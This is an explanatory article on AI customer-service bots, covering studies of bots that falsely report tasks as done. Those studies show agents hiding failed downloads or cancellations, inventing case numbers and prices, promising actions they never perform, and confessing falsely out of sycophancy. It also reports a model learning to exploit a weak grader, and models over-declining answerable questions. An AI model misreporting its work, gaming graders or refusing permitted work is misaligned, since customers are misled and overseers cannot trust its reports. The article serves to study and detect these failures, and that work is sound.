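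Agents can also be less likely to report a failure when they have a second task to do afterwards. In some of the tests, the agent had to download a file and then do something else with it. When the researchers removed the second step, the share of download failures that went unreported fell from 90 to 70 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 90 to 76 percent for Kimi K2 and from 62.5 to 60 percent for GLM-4.5. Guo and colleagues suspect that the later task gives an agent something positive to report. If the same happens in customer service, a bot asked to cancel one order and place another might confirm the new order and leave out the failed cancellation.

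A model with a useful estimate of its chance of being right may not act on that estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured this in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google.

In that study's 1,000 trials without a stated threshold, Gemma tended to decline to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39 percent. By the formula above, answering at 39 percent confidence makes sense only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.64 points. When the researchers stated a threshold, Gemma gave its confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

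*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether models could follow a threshold for answering when they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. The test gave each of twelve versions of four small open models its own answer to a question, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold for giving it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they still barely adjusted to the threshold when they had to decide about their own answers without help.

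### What a later admission is worth

The Facebook bot first insisted that it was escalating the case and later said that it had faked the case number. At least one of those statements was false, and the second isn't more reliable just because it was a confession. A customer who asks "Did you make that up?" suggests an answer, and the model may be agreeing with it.

Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. OpenAI has found that models can become too agreeable when training puts too much weight on what users prefer. A sycophantic bot might falsely confess to faking a ticket, just as it might abandon a correct answer when a customer disputes it.

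How much an admission proves depends on how often the bot also admits to things it didn't do. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a bot confesses in 90 percent of cases where it faked a ticket and in 40 percent of cases where the ticket is genuine. If half of the disputed tickets are fake, the chance that a ticket is fake after a confession is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69

The confession raises the chance from 50 to only 69 percent. The result also depends heavily on how likely a fake was to begin with:

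| Chance of a fake before asking | After a confession | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 23% | 2% |
| 50% | 69% | 14% |
| 90% | 95% | 60% |

The first row uses the estimated share of false success claims in Advani's airline and shop conversations. If a company questioned its bot about every claim of success, more than three quarters of the confessions would be false. The last row might apply to a bot that has no tool for opening tickets. Its claim to have opened one was already very doubtful, so a confession adds little and a denial should not reassure anyone.

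A company could replace these invented rates with real ones by testing its bot on past conversations, some with a ticket on record and some without. It could ask the same accusing question in each and count how often the bot says it failed. It could then repeat the test with a neutral question, such as "What is the status of my ticket?"

An admission is more useful if staff can check it. They can check "The ticket tool returned an error" against a particular line in the log, but "I generated a fake Case ID" describes how the model produced the text, which the model may not be able to report accurately. For a single disputed ticket, it is simpler to look in the ticket system.

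### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to get more reliable admissions by asking for them routinely and rewarding only their accuracy. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers the user and is then asked, in a separate message, for a confession. The model must list the instructions it was supposed to follow, say whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about.

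During training, a second model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for confessing that it broke a rule. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used this procedure in 25 percent of the training and ordinary task training in the rest.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the numbers 12 and 18 after its sentences, but the word counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. A service bot could make a similar report after falsely telling a customer that it had changed every order.

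OpenAI also tested whether a weak grader would spoil the method. It trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool and used an equally weak one for the confessions. The model learned to exploit the first grader, so its answers scored higher with that grader while a stronger one rated them less accurate. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its failures. OpenAI suggests this happened because telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will convince the grader.

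Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of failures it didn't confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 percent if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, and 44 percent if it broke them in 10 percent.

False confessions also matter to a company, because each one sends staff to check a conversation that went well. Suppose a bot fails in 5 percent of 10,000 conversations, confesses to 90 percent of its failures, and falsely confesses in 5 percent of the other conversations. Staff would have to check 925 conversations, of which 450 would be real failures. OpenAI says errors in confessions are usually harmless and come from confusion, but support staff still have to deal with them.

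OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it, and the customer still receives the original reply unless the company acts on the confession. Confessions also shouldn't cause needless refusals, because the training doesn't change the reward for the main answer. The main weakness is that a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI found that this explained most missed confessions. In December 2025, OpenAI described the method as a proof of concept that it had not yet trained on a large scale.

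### Rewarding admissions in the main answer

Customers would benefit more directly if the bot admitted failure in its normal reply. To reduce o3's false claims, OpenAI gave models tasks they could not complete and rewarded them for saying so. This mainly improves the models' reporting, not their ability to complete tasks. It could also teach a model to give up on difficult tasks it could have finished, unless the training also includes enough difficult tasks that are possible.

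Smyth and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit doesn't carry over well to other kinds of work. The three GPT-5.6 models they tested came out after OpenAI had introduced this training. When these models left a file review incomplete, they explicitly claimed full coverage in 48 percent of cases, and 94 percent of their reports were misleading once omissions are included. The training may still have helped, since the test didn't compare them with GPT-5.6 models trained without it. The tasks were also different, because the file reviews were possible and the agents didn't finish them.

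Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to decline a question when its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. The training used 2,276 trivia questions and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model did not learn a consistent rule. It answered 31 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A later version trained on four thresholds did better, but at 0.75 it still scored no higher than a model that always declines.

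### Permission to give up

A company that rents a finished model can't usually change its training in this way, but it can change the instructions. Guo and colleagues' instruction to report problems made agents more truthful, but we don't know whether it would also make them give up on tasks they could do, because none of the tasks in the test was possible as requested. An agent that always gave up would have looked perfectly honest in this test but would be useless to customers.

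Moon's study shows how large that drawback can be. Moon gave twelve small models trivia questions that all had answers, under a scoring rule with a threshold of 0.75. The models declined 20 percent of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they declined 91 percent.

The models were also more accurate when they did answer, but they withheld many right answers. Moon's averages imply roughly these results for 1,000 questions:

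| Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 475 | 525 | 0 |
| Answer or "I abstain" | 75 | 15 | 910 |

The added line prevented about 510 wrong answers but also about 400 right ones. If declining has no other downside, the line is worthwhile only when the harm of a wrong answer is at least 0.8 times the benefit of a right one. In customer service, declining also takes up staff time, so the harm would have to be greater.

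With the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share of declined questions by less than one percentage point. By contrast, a sentence that gave permission to decline but no threshold led the models to decline 55 percent of questions, compared with 4 percent when the prompt mentioned neither. A company therefore can't assume that a small model will follow an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90 percent sure", even if adding it makes the bot decline more often.

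Guo and colleagues' tasks required strict answer formats that left agents little room to report a failure. Moon's format included a way to decline, and the models used it heavily. If a service bot has to fill in a form after each request, the form should at least have an option for "not completed".

Moon's questions differ from a request that a bot has no means of fulfilling. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that situation because, as Moon explains, it measures whether models decline questions that can't be answered. A company needs to test its bot on such questions and also on requests that the bot can handle, to see how many of those it needlessly refuses.

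### Checking an answer before giving it

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to decide when a model should decline. The model answers the same question twice, then compares the two answers. If they agree, it gives the first one, and if they don't, it declines. Their scores make it possible to work out what happened per 100 SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention a penalty:

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Declined, without and with the check |
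|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check prevented between 10 and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it also prevented between 3 and 13 right ones. For all four models, the check was worthwhile if a wrong answer did at least about half as much harm as a right answer did good, again assuming that declining does neither good nor harm. The trade-off was better than in Moon's study, although the models and questions were different. Accuracy still fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

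The check mostly turns wrong answers into refusals, so it doesn't help the models solve more problems. In a different version, Kalai and colleagues told the models never to decline and had them choose the better of their two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two percentage points.

In customer service, this check works best for questions about rules and prices. A bot could compare two answers about a bereavement discount before sending either, although both could repeat the same mistake. But it can't safely issue a refund twice to compare the results, and two identical claims that the refund went through wouldn't prove that it was recorded.

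Moon tested another approach, in which a program outside the model decides whether to send its answer. The model answers the question and is then asked in a new chat whether the answer is correct. The program converts the result into a probability by comparing it with questions whose answers are known, and withholds the answer if the probability is below a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program sent 46 percent of answers, of which 71 percent were correct. At 0.9, it sent 4 percent, of which 89 percent were correct.

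The program applies the threshold consistently, but its probabilities can be wrong for a new kind of question. Moon set it up with one collection of trivia questions, then used it on a harder collection at a threshold of 0.75. The program let through 29 percent of answers and scored worse than if it had declined every question. A shop that set up such a program with questions about returns would have to test it again before using it for warranty claims.

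Small changes to the instructions can also undo a model's tendency to decline. Moon's first specially trained model answered only 1 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.75. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90 percent. Companies often want their service bots to be brief, so they should retest for false claims and needless refusals even after changes that seem only stylistic.

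## Checking the bot's work and handing the customer to a person

Better training and instructions make false claims of success less common, but some will remain. If an action is recorded in a system the company can read, an ordinary program can check the bot's claim against the record before the customer sees the claim.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer has returned a kettle and wants the $60 back. In a well-built system, the refund goes like this:

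1. A program reads the order and saves the details: $60 paid, $0 refunded, kettle received.
2. The model sends a tool call for a $60 refund. The program checks it against the refund policy and passes it to the payment system.
3. The payment system returns a result, such as "request accepted".
4. The program reads the order again.
5. It compares the two readings. The refunded amount should have risen by exactly $60.
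6. The bot tells the customer, and the program fills in the amount and status from the second reading.

If the comparison fails, the bot says that it couldn't confirm the refund, and the program passes the case to staff. Leaving out a step lets a false success through:

| Missing step | What may lie behind "I've refunded $60" |
|---|---|
| Tool call | The model wrote the sentence without requesting a refund |
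| Reading the result | The tool returned an error |
| Second reading | The payment system accepted the request but never carried it out |
| Comparison | The refund was $6, or it went to a different order |
| Waiting for the comparison | The message went out before the program found the problem |

The program should also list every order that fits the customer's request before it starts checking. If it checks only the orders the agent tried to change, it could miss a case like the t-shirt conversation described earlier, in which one pending order never changed.

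When the payment system doesn't reply, the refund may or may not have gone through, and a second request could pay the customer twice. An engineering post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends giving each action a unique key. If the payment system receives the same key again, it returns the original result and doesn't issue another refund.

### Checks that pass when they shouldn't

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes that an agent's step should end only when a separate check passes, regardless of whether the agent claims to have finished. The agent must not be able to alter the check.

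But the check can be faulty too. In their own released code, which had passed review, the three researchers found 47 checks that could pass because what they were supposed to examine was missing. One was meant to catch invented legal citations. It recognized citations by matching them against a list of real ones, so it never examined an invented case from a series of court reports that wasn't on the list.

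They repaired the checks and tested them on 209 deliberately damaged outputs, and none got through. When they introduced new kinds of damage, 23.3 percent got through. A company can test its refund check the same way, using a refund that never happened, one for the wrong amount and one on another customer's order. It should keep adding new kinds of error.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn against letting the agent supply the value that the check uses. If a program asks the model how much it refunded and compares the answer with the model's message to the customer, the two will probably match even if no refund was made.

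### Asking the customer before changing the record

A check after the bot acts may come too late, because the company can't always undo the change. If the bot cancels a customer's booking by mistake, the flight may have sold out by the time anyone notices.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench conversations handled by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 reasoning model. Between 14 and 18 percent of the agents' steps changed a record, and most of the others gathered information. The researchers compared the number of steps of each kind with the number in a correct solution, then estimated how each extra or missing step affected the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

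In the airline tasks, each extra or missing change to a record cut Claude's odds of success by 96 percent, and each extra or missing information step cut them by 19 percent. If Claude would otherwise have succeeded 80 percent of the time, one extra or missing change would lower that to 14 percent, and one extra or missing information step would lower it to 76 percent. The other models showed a similar pattern.

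The way τ-bench scores conversations partly explains this result. An unwanted change to the database causes a failure almost by definition, while an unnecessary lookup does no harm. Still, a company would have to guard only about one step in six.

The team's safeguard is also called *SABER*. Before the agent changes a record, a second model describes the change in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. The safeguard also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and removes less useful parts of the conversation from its context. In one example, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow, and the agent decides to cancel the flight. When asked to confirm, the customer chooses to keep the ticket.

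The team corrected errors in τ-bench, then tested the safeguard on the corrected version. In the airline tasks, Qwen3's success rate rose from 58 percent to about 68 percent with either the confirmations or the reminders, and to 79 percent with both. In the shop tasks, it rose from 67 percent to about 81 percent with either one, but only to 78 percent with both. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5 improved by three points in the airline tasks and two in the shop tasks, while Claude improved by eight in the airline tasks and lost one in the shop tasks.

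A language model played the customers in these tests, and real customers may say yes without reading the question. Customers also confirm a change before it happens, so the program still has to read the record afterwards to check whether the change worked.

### Correct records and misinformed customers

The record can also be right while the customer has been told something false. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among conversations that τ-bench had scored as successes. They used GPT-5 to judge each conversation on six points:

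- whether the agent followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it claimed
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

As mentioned earlier, 27 to 78 percent of successes failed on at least one point, depending on the model and the business. In the shop, counting only successes with no such failures lowered GPT-5's success rate from 79 to 58 percent and Mistral-Large-3's from 68 to 16 percent. Mistral's agent made up prices, confirmation numbers and flight details.

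GPT-5 failed in a different way. After a customer agreed to an action, it sometimes promised to carry it out but never made the tool call. If the policy forbids a cancellation and the agent promises one but does nothing, the database is still correct and the test counts a success, although the customer believes the flight is cancelled. Some runs succeeded only because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could do something it shouldn't have.

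The standard is strict because it counts one misstatement as much as an unauthorized refund. People checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's findings and confirmed 89 percent, so most of the reported violations were real, but the check doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed.

A company therefore has to check the message as well as the record. In the refund example, the program does this by filling in the amount and status itself. It also checks the refund policy before the payment system acts, because a forbidden refund would pass the later comparison.

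### When the customer can see the result

Customers can sometimes do part of the checking. This may be why false success made up only 3 percent of failures in the telecom conversations that Advani studied, compared with 45 to 47 percent for the airline and the shop. In telecom, 79 percent of failures were honest, compared with 38 percent for the airline and 28 percent for the shop.

Advani hypothesizes that a customer who can see that the phone still has no service can contradict the bot, which gives the model new information and makes it harder to end the conversation with a false claim. However, there were few cases, and telecom was the only one of the three businesses where the customer could see whether the fix had worked. It also differed from the other two in other respects.

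Errors in the test may be one of those differences. Cuadron and colleagues found wrong answers in τ-bench's airline and shop tasks and report that *τ²-bench* kept them, whereas the telecom tasks were new. An agent that handled a faulty task properly and truthfully reported its work could count as a false success. This would make the gap between the businesses look larger than it is and the overall estimate of 6 percent too high. Some of the errors may have been gone before Advani's study, since agents passed 78 percent of his airline conversations, above the ceiling of roughly 70 percent that Cuadron and colleagues had estimated.

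Letting customers see the record costs a company little, so it needn't wait for better evidence. The order system can send the confirmation, with a link to a page showing the current status. If Fisk Bennett could have looked up his case number, he would have known at once that the ticket didn't exist.

### Searching transcripts for false success

A program can't always read the record, for instance when it belongs to a courier. In those cases, many companies have another language model, called an AI judge, read the conversation and decide whether the bot completed the task.

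Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several sets of instructions. He used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well they separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. The best judge reached 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Giving the judges the full task description, including the expected actions, didn't help.

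The judges seem to have relied on the bot's tone. Among both failed and successful conversations, they rated those in which the bot confidently claimed completion as more complete than those in which it admitted failure. False successes contain the same confident claims that the judges took as evidence of completion.

Simple text classifiers did better. They count the words and word pairs in a conversation, give more weight to those that are rare in other conversations, and learn from labeled examples which ones tend to go with false success. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that weren't in their training data. They need about a thousandth of a second per conversation, compared with four seconds for a judge.

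The classifiers had an advantage, however, because Advani selected the false successes by their claims of completion but didn't select the real successes by wording. A classifier could therefore do fairly well just by recognizing such claims, whether or not they were true. The same selection may have lowered the judges' scores, because a correct refusal counts as a real success but can look like unfinished work. When Advani removed the last message, the classifier's score hardly fell, so it must also have used other parts of the conversation. A fairer test would compare the false successes only with real successes that also end with a claim of completion.

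His figures also show how much work a classifier would leave for staff. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations that ended in real or false success, with about 700 false ones among them:

| Conversations flagged | False successes found | False alarms | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 360 | 140 | about 350 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | about 200 |
| 2,000 | 620 | 1,380 | about 80 |

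If staff review 1,000 conversations, half of their checks turn up nothing, and about 200 customers still have a false confirmation.

Advani reports that when a tenth of conversations are flagged, a classifier catches 72 percent of false successes and the best judge catches only 13 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because nearly half of the conversations in the judge's test were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the conversations could catch at most 21 percent of them. But the judge also does badly on the mix of conversations in the table, where the same cutoff would catch about 90 of the 700 false successes and raise about 740 false alarms.

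The classifiers don't transfer well to a new business. When Advani trained them on the airline's conversations and tested them on the shop's, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new business brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83 but made a more complex one worse. A classifier trained on conversations by 2024 models scored 0.73 on conversations by newer models, so a company would also need new examples when it changes its bot's model.

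Other researchers have had better results with AI judges. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its judge could generally recognize false claims of success from the agent's tool calls. In one case, an agent wrote in an email that it had attached a handbook, but its tool call contained no attachment. Checking a claim like this is narrower than judging whether a whole task succeeded. Advani's judges are also older models, and newer ones may do better.

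If a company uses both a judge and a record check, it should close a case only when both approve. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that under this rule the judge can't let through anything the record check would have stopped, so the only errors it can add are false alarms.

### Rules that end a loop

A conversation loop changes nothing in the record, so comparing readings of the record won't necessarily end the loop. A program outside the model can end it by counting failed attempts.

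The program can start by checking for identical tool calls. If the agent makes the same call twice with the same details and gets the same result, the program should block a third attempt unless waiting might help, as it would have with the late deliveries in Vending-Bench. The program should also count errors from each tool, because agents often change a failed call slightly before retrying it. *RiskWebWorld* (2026), a test of agents that manage risks for online shops, describes a small model that kept trying to enter text into parts of a page that don't accept any, despite repeated error messages.

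Repeated answers are harder to catch because the wording changes, but all three replies in the lamp example came from the same help page. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* gives every help entry a permanent number and links each answer to an entry. A program could use those links to detect when the bot repeats advice the customer has already tried, even in different words.

A limit on failed turns, those that neither change the record nor bring new information, covers the remaining cases. The limit on clarifying questions in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* works similarly. In *How to time the chatbot-to-human handoff* (2026), the consulting firm Cognizant argues against fixed caps of three or four turns because they ignore the context. It offers no data, but a customer with five orders to change may well need ten useful turns. Counting only failed turns avoids this problem. However, a company that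 judges its bot by its containment rate has a reason to set even this limit too high.

The limit must apply to the whole conversation. If each return to an earlier step restores the number of attempts, two steps can keep restarting each other forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a process must end if it has a fixed total number of restarts, R, and a fixed number of attempts at each step. The most attempts it can make is

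(R + 1) × (attempts allowed at all steps together)

A bot that may try three times to find an order, twice to change it and twice to confirm the result can make up to seven attempts. If it may also restart the whole process twice, the maximum is 21, which is probably more than a customer would tolerate.

The bot should stop trying to solve the problem as soon as a customer asks for a person. The program can offer a button for this and check the customer's messages for such requests, so that the handover doesn't depend on the model. The law may also require a way to reach a person.

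### When handing over is worth the cost

A bot can hand a customer to a person before it fails. Researchers were trying to predict the right moment for a handover before service bots ran on language models. *Time to Transfer* (2020) describes programs that monitor a chat for signs of failure, such as an angry customer, and treats a slightly early handover as only partly wrong. *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff* (2021) predicts handovers and customer satisfaction together. *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (2022) adds the customer's state and the cost of staff.

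DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn the decision into a formula. A model should act on its own only if its chance of being right is greater than

1 − (cost of asking a person / cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as asking a person, the model needs a chance above 75 percent.

For a service bot, an attempt also costs something, and a failed attempt delays the customer, who then still needs a member of staff. Suppose an attempt costs 0.5, the delay after a failure costs 4 and a staff member's time costs 6. These numbers are invented, and the unit could be dollars. If the bot succeeds with probability p and always admits failure, trying costs on average

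0.5 + (1 − p) × (4 + 6)

Handing the customer to a person at once costs 6. Trying first is cheaper when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 5.5, where p is the bot's chance of success, so the bot should try only if p is above 45 percent.

Now suppose that 36 percent of failures are false successes that nobody detects, as in Advani's data, and that each costs 40 in lost trust, missed deadlines and later repairs. The average cost of a failure becomes

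0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 40 = 20.8

The bot should then try only if 20.8 × (1 − p) is less than 5.5, which requires a chance of success above about 74 percent. Better detection lowers the threshold again:

| Detection of false success | Undetected share of failures | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 74% |
| Classifier that catches 72% | 10% | 58% |
| Record check that catches 90% | 3.6% | 50% |
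| Perfect | 0% | 45% |

The table leaves out the cost of the checks and false alarms, but it suggests that checking the record can be worthwhile because it lets the bot safely attempt more requests. The threshold also depends on how busy the staff are. If their time costs 9 and the bot always admits failure, the bot should try whenever its chance of success is above 35 percent.

The company should repeat the calculation after every failed attempt. A bot might have a 60 percent chance of solving the problem at first and only 30 percent after one suggestion fails, in which case it should try once and then hand the customer to a person. For the customer with the lamp, the chance was close to zero from the start. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the same idea while a model is still working on an answer, but there the task goes to a stronger model instead of a person.

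All this requires a realistic estimate of p, which models are poor at providing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decision tasks, such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the combinations of model and situation. If a bot with a threshold of 74 percent overestimates its chance of success by 20 points, it will attempt requests with a real chance of only 54 percent. Attempting such a request costs about 10 on average, while handing it over would cost 6.

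The models also differed widely in how accurate a prediction had to be before they acted on it instead of asking for a person. When the researchers told them the likely accuracy, GPT-5-mini tended to act above about 53 percent, while several others asked for a person even at 90 percent. Telling GPT-5-mini how much an error would cost and letting it reason longer raised its share of correct decisions from 65 to 87 percent.

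Training a small Qwen model to work through the calculation raised its share to 100 percent, but the share fell to about 84 percent when the researchers stopped supplying the accuracy figure. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring how often its bot succeeds with each type of request and having a program do the calculation.

### After the handover

A handover can also fail. Before the bot announces it, the program should check that the case is in the staff's queue and take the case number from the ticket system. If nobody is available, the bot should tell the customer when someone will be.

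Cognizant recommends sending staff a short summary so the customer doesn't have to repeat everything. But if the bot writes the summary, it may repeat any false claim it made to the customer. A staff member who reads "refund issued" could send the customer away again, so the summary should come with the tool results and the latest reading of the record.

There is little published evidence on what happens to customers after a handover. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* reports that reviewers comparing samples of real conversations rated 89.5 percent of the new system's sessions as accurate, compared with 79 percent of the old one's. These figures come from the company behind the paper, and they don't show whether customers who were handed over got their problems solved. Cognizant advises companies to track whether those problems were solved, how long the solution took and how customers responded, and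 to use the results to adjust the timing of handovers.

The company also needs this information for the threshold calculation, which assumes that staff solve every case they receive. If they don't, a handover costs more than 6, and the company has to follow those cases to the end to find out how much more.

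## How companies count solved cases, and what they did when bots failed

A company has to follow each case to the end to find out how often its bot solves problems. Counting the conversations that never reached staff is much easier, but that count also includes customers who gave up or left with a false confirmation.

### Containment, deflection and resolution

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without reaching a member of staff:

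containment rate = (all conversations − conversations handed to staff) / all conversations

Deflection is the number of calls and messages that the bot saves staff from answering. Companies can only estimate it, because they can't observe what customers would have done without the bot. Someone who asks a bot about opening hours might never have phoned, so a contained conversation doesn't always save a call. And if a customer gives up on the bot and then phones, the bot hasn't saved a call.

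A case is resolved when the customer's problem is solved, but companies usually infer this from what the customer does. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* separates a "hard" resolution, which usually requires the customer to confirm the fix, from a "soft" one, in which the customer leaves without asking for more help. A case in which the bot falsely claims success can be counted as either. The simulated customer with the t-shirt orders left satisfied, and a real customer in that position might well have confirmed the fix by writing "Thanks, that's everything."

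### An example with 1,000 conversations

Suppose a shop's bot has 1,000 conversations in a week. At the 6 percent rate estimated from Advani's data, 60 of them would be false successes. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| What happened | Conversations | Contained | Solved by the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot solved the problem | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| The customer gave up | 140 | Yes | No |
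| The bot falsely said the task was done | 60 | Yes | No |
| The bot handed the customer to staff | 300 | No | No |

If the shop counts every contained conversation as solved, it will report that the bot solved 70 percent of conversations, when it solved only 50 percent. Its dashboard will list 700 conversations as solved, including 200 that were not.

The shop can raise its containment rate without helping anyone. If it hides the button for reaching staff, and 100 of the 300 customers who would have used it give up, containment rises to 80 percent. If it trains the bot to recognize 100 of the 140 cases it can't solve and hand them over, containment falls to 60 percent, even though 100 more customers get help.

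Counting only confirmed resolutions causes a different error. Suppose 200 of the customers whose problem was solved say thanks, and so do 40 of those who received a false confirmation. The measured rate would be 24 percent, less than half the true figure, and one in six of the confirmed cases would still be false.

A sample gives a better estimate. Staff could pick 200 of the 700 contained conversations at random, check each record, and contact the customer if the record is unclear. If they found 58 unsolved cases, or 29 percent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The shop could then conclude that its bot solved between 46 and 53 percent of all conversations.

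### Paying for each resolved case

How a company counts solved cases can also determine what it pays. Intercom, a customer service software company, charges $0.99 for each "outcome" from its bot, Fin. The most common outcome is a resolution. According to Fin's pricing page, a case counts as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence.

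| What happens | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| The customer replies "Ok thanks" | Yes |
| The customer gets an answer and doesn't reply for 24 hours | Yes |
| The customer is frustrated with the answer and just leaves | Yes |
| The customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question | No |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person | No |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom deducts the charge |
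| Fin hands the customer over because the company's own procedure tells it to | Yes |

According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a company can set Fin to collect information when a customer asks for a person. If the customer then stops replying without supplying it, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This conflicts with a promise on the same page not to charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human "at any point".

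In the example above, Intercom would charge at most $693 for the 700 contained conversations, or $1.39 for each problem the bot solved. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because some of the 140 customers who gave up would have left after a clarifying question or come back to the same chat.

Under these rules, Intercom earns 99 cents when a customer gives up after an answer and nothing when Fin decides by itself to hand the customer over. The company that uses Fin also saves staff time when a customer gives up, at least until the customer phones or stops buying. This doesn't mean that Intercom designs Fin to make customers give up, since companies can look up every conversation they paid for and might leave if they found many that went badly. A fee per message would be worse, because the vendor would earn more the longer a customer was stuck in a loop.

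The deduction for returning customers also has a gap. It doesn't cover people who call, email or start a new chat, as evidueMaker (2026) pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on Intercom's user forum. The poster was considering building a product to audit these charges, and so had an interest in the problem being real. Nobody who replied could say how often customers came back by another route.

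One person who replied had audited Fin's resolutions at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful in which the customer was still struggling. Most of those customers had not followed Fin's directions or did not like a correct answer. That result is far better than the invented shop's. But another forum user complained in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved* (2026) that many assumed resolutions were not resolved, usually when the question was complex or personal. The two companies may get different questions. Reading the conversations also can't show whether a refund was actually made.

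Others in the first thread suggested measuring the problem by matching each resolved conversation with any call, email or new chat from the same customer within 72 hours, and again within seven days. Someone would then read a sample to separate new problems from old ones. If the bot can issue refunds or change subscriptions, the company would also compare those conversations with its billing records.

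### When the definition changes

A reported rate can also rise because the vendor changes the formula. Zendesk, another seller of customer service software, used to count an automated resolution in a chat after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation had found the bot's response relevant, which was a stricter test than silence alone.

Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) introduced two categories of resolution. In a "contained" resolution, the bot handles a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. A "verified" resolution needs additional signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Until May 18, 2026, the automated resolution rate included only verified resolutions, but since then it has included both.

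Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 350 end in a verified resolution, 250 in a contained resolution, and 300 in a handover, while 100 consist only of small talk. The rate is 35 percent under the old formula and 60 percent under the new one, with no change in the bot or its customers.

Zendesk told companies to expect a higher rate, and its dashboard shows the two categories separately. Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past conversations, so the dashboard's history uses the same definitions throughout. A manager who compares the new dashboard with a report saved the year before could still mistake the higher rate for progress.

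Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, so its billing is stricter than its headline rate. But Zendesk doesn't explain in its announcement what the additional signals are. If they come only from the conversation, Zendesk could easily miss false claims of success, as the AI judges in Advani's study did.

### The case for automation

A bot can answer many customers at once, at any hour. Many of their questions are simple and repetitive, such as how to reset a password. When a bot handles these, customers don't have to wait for a person, and staff have more time for harder cases.

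Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its AI assistant handled two thirds of customer inquiries, improved response times by 82 percent and reduced repeat issues by 25 percent (CX Dive, 2025). The drop in repeat issues is the most useful figure here, because customers who gave up or got a false confirmation often have to contact the company again. The figure would be more convincing if Klarna had explained whether it counted customers who came back by phone or email.

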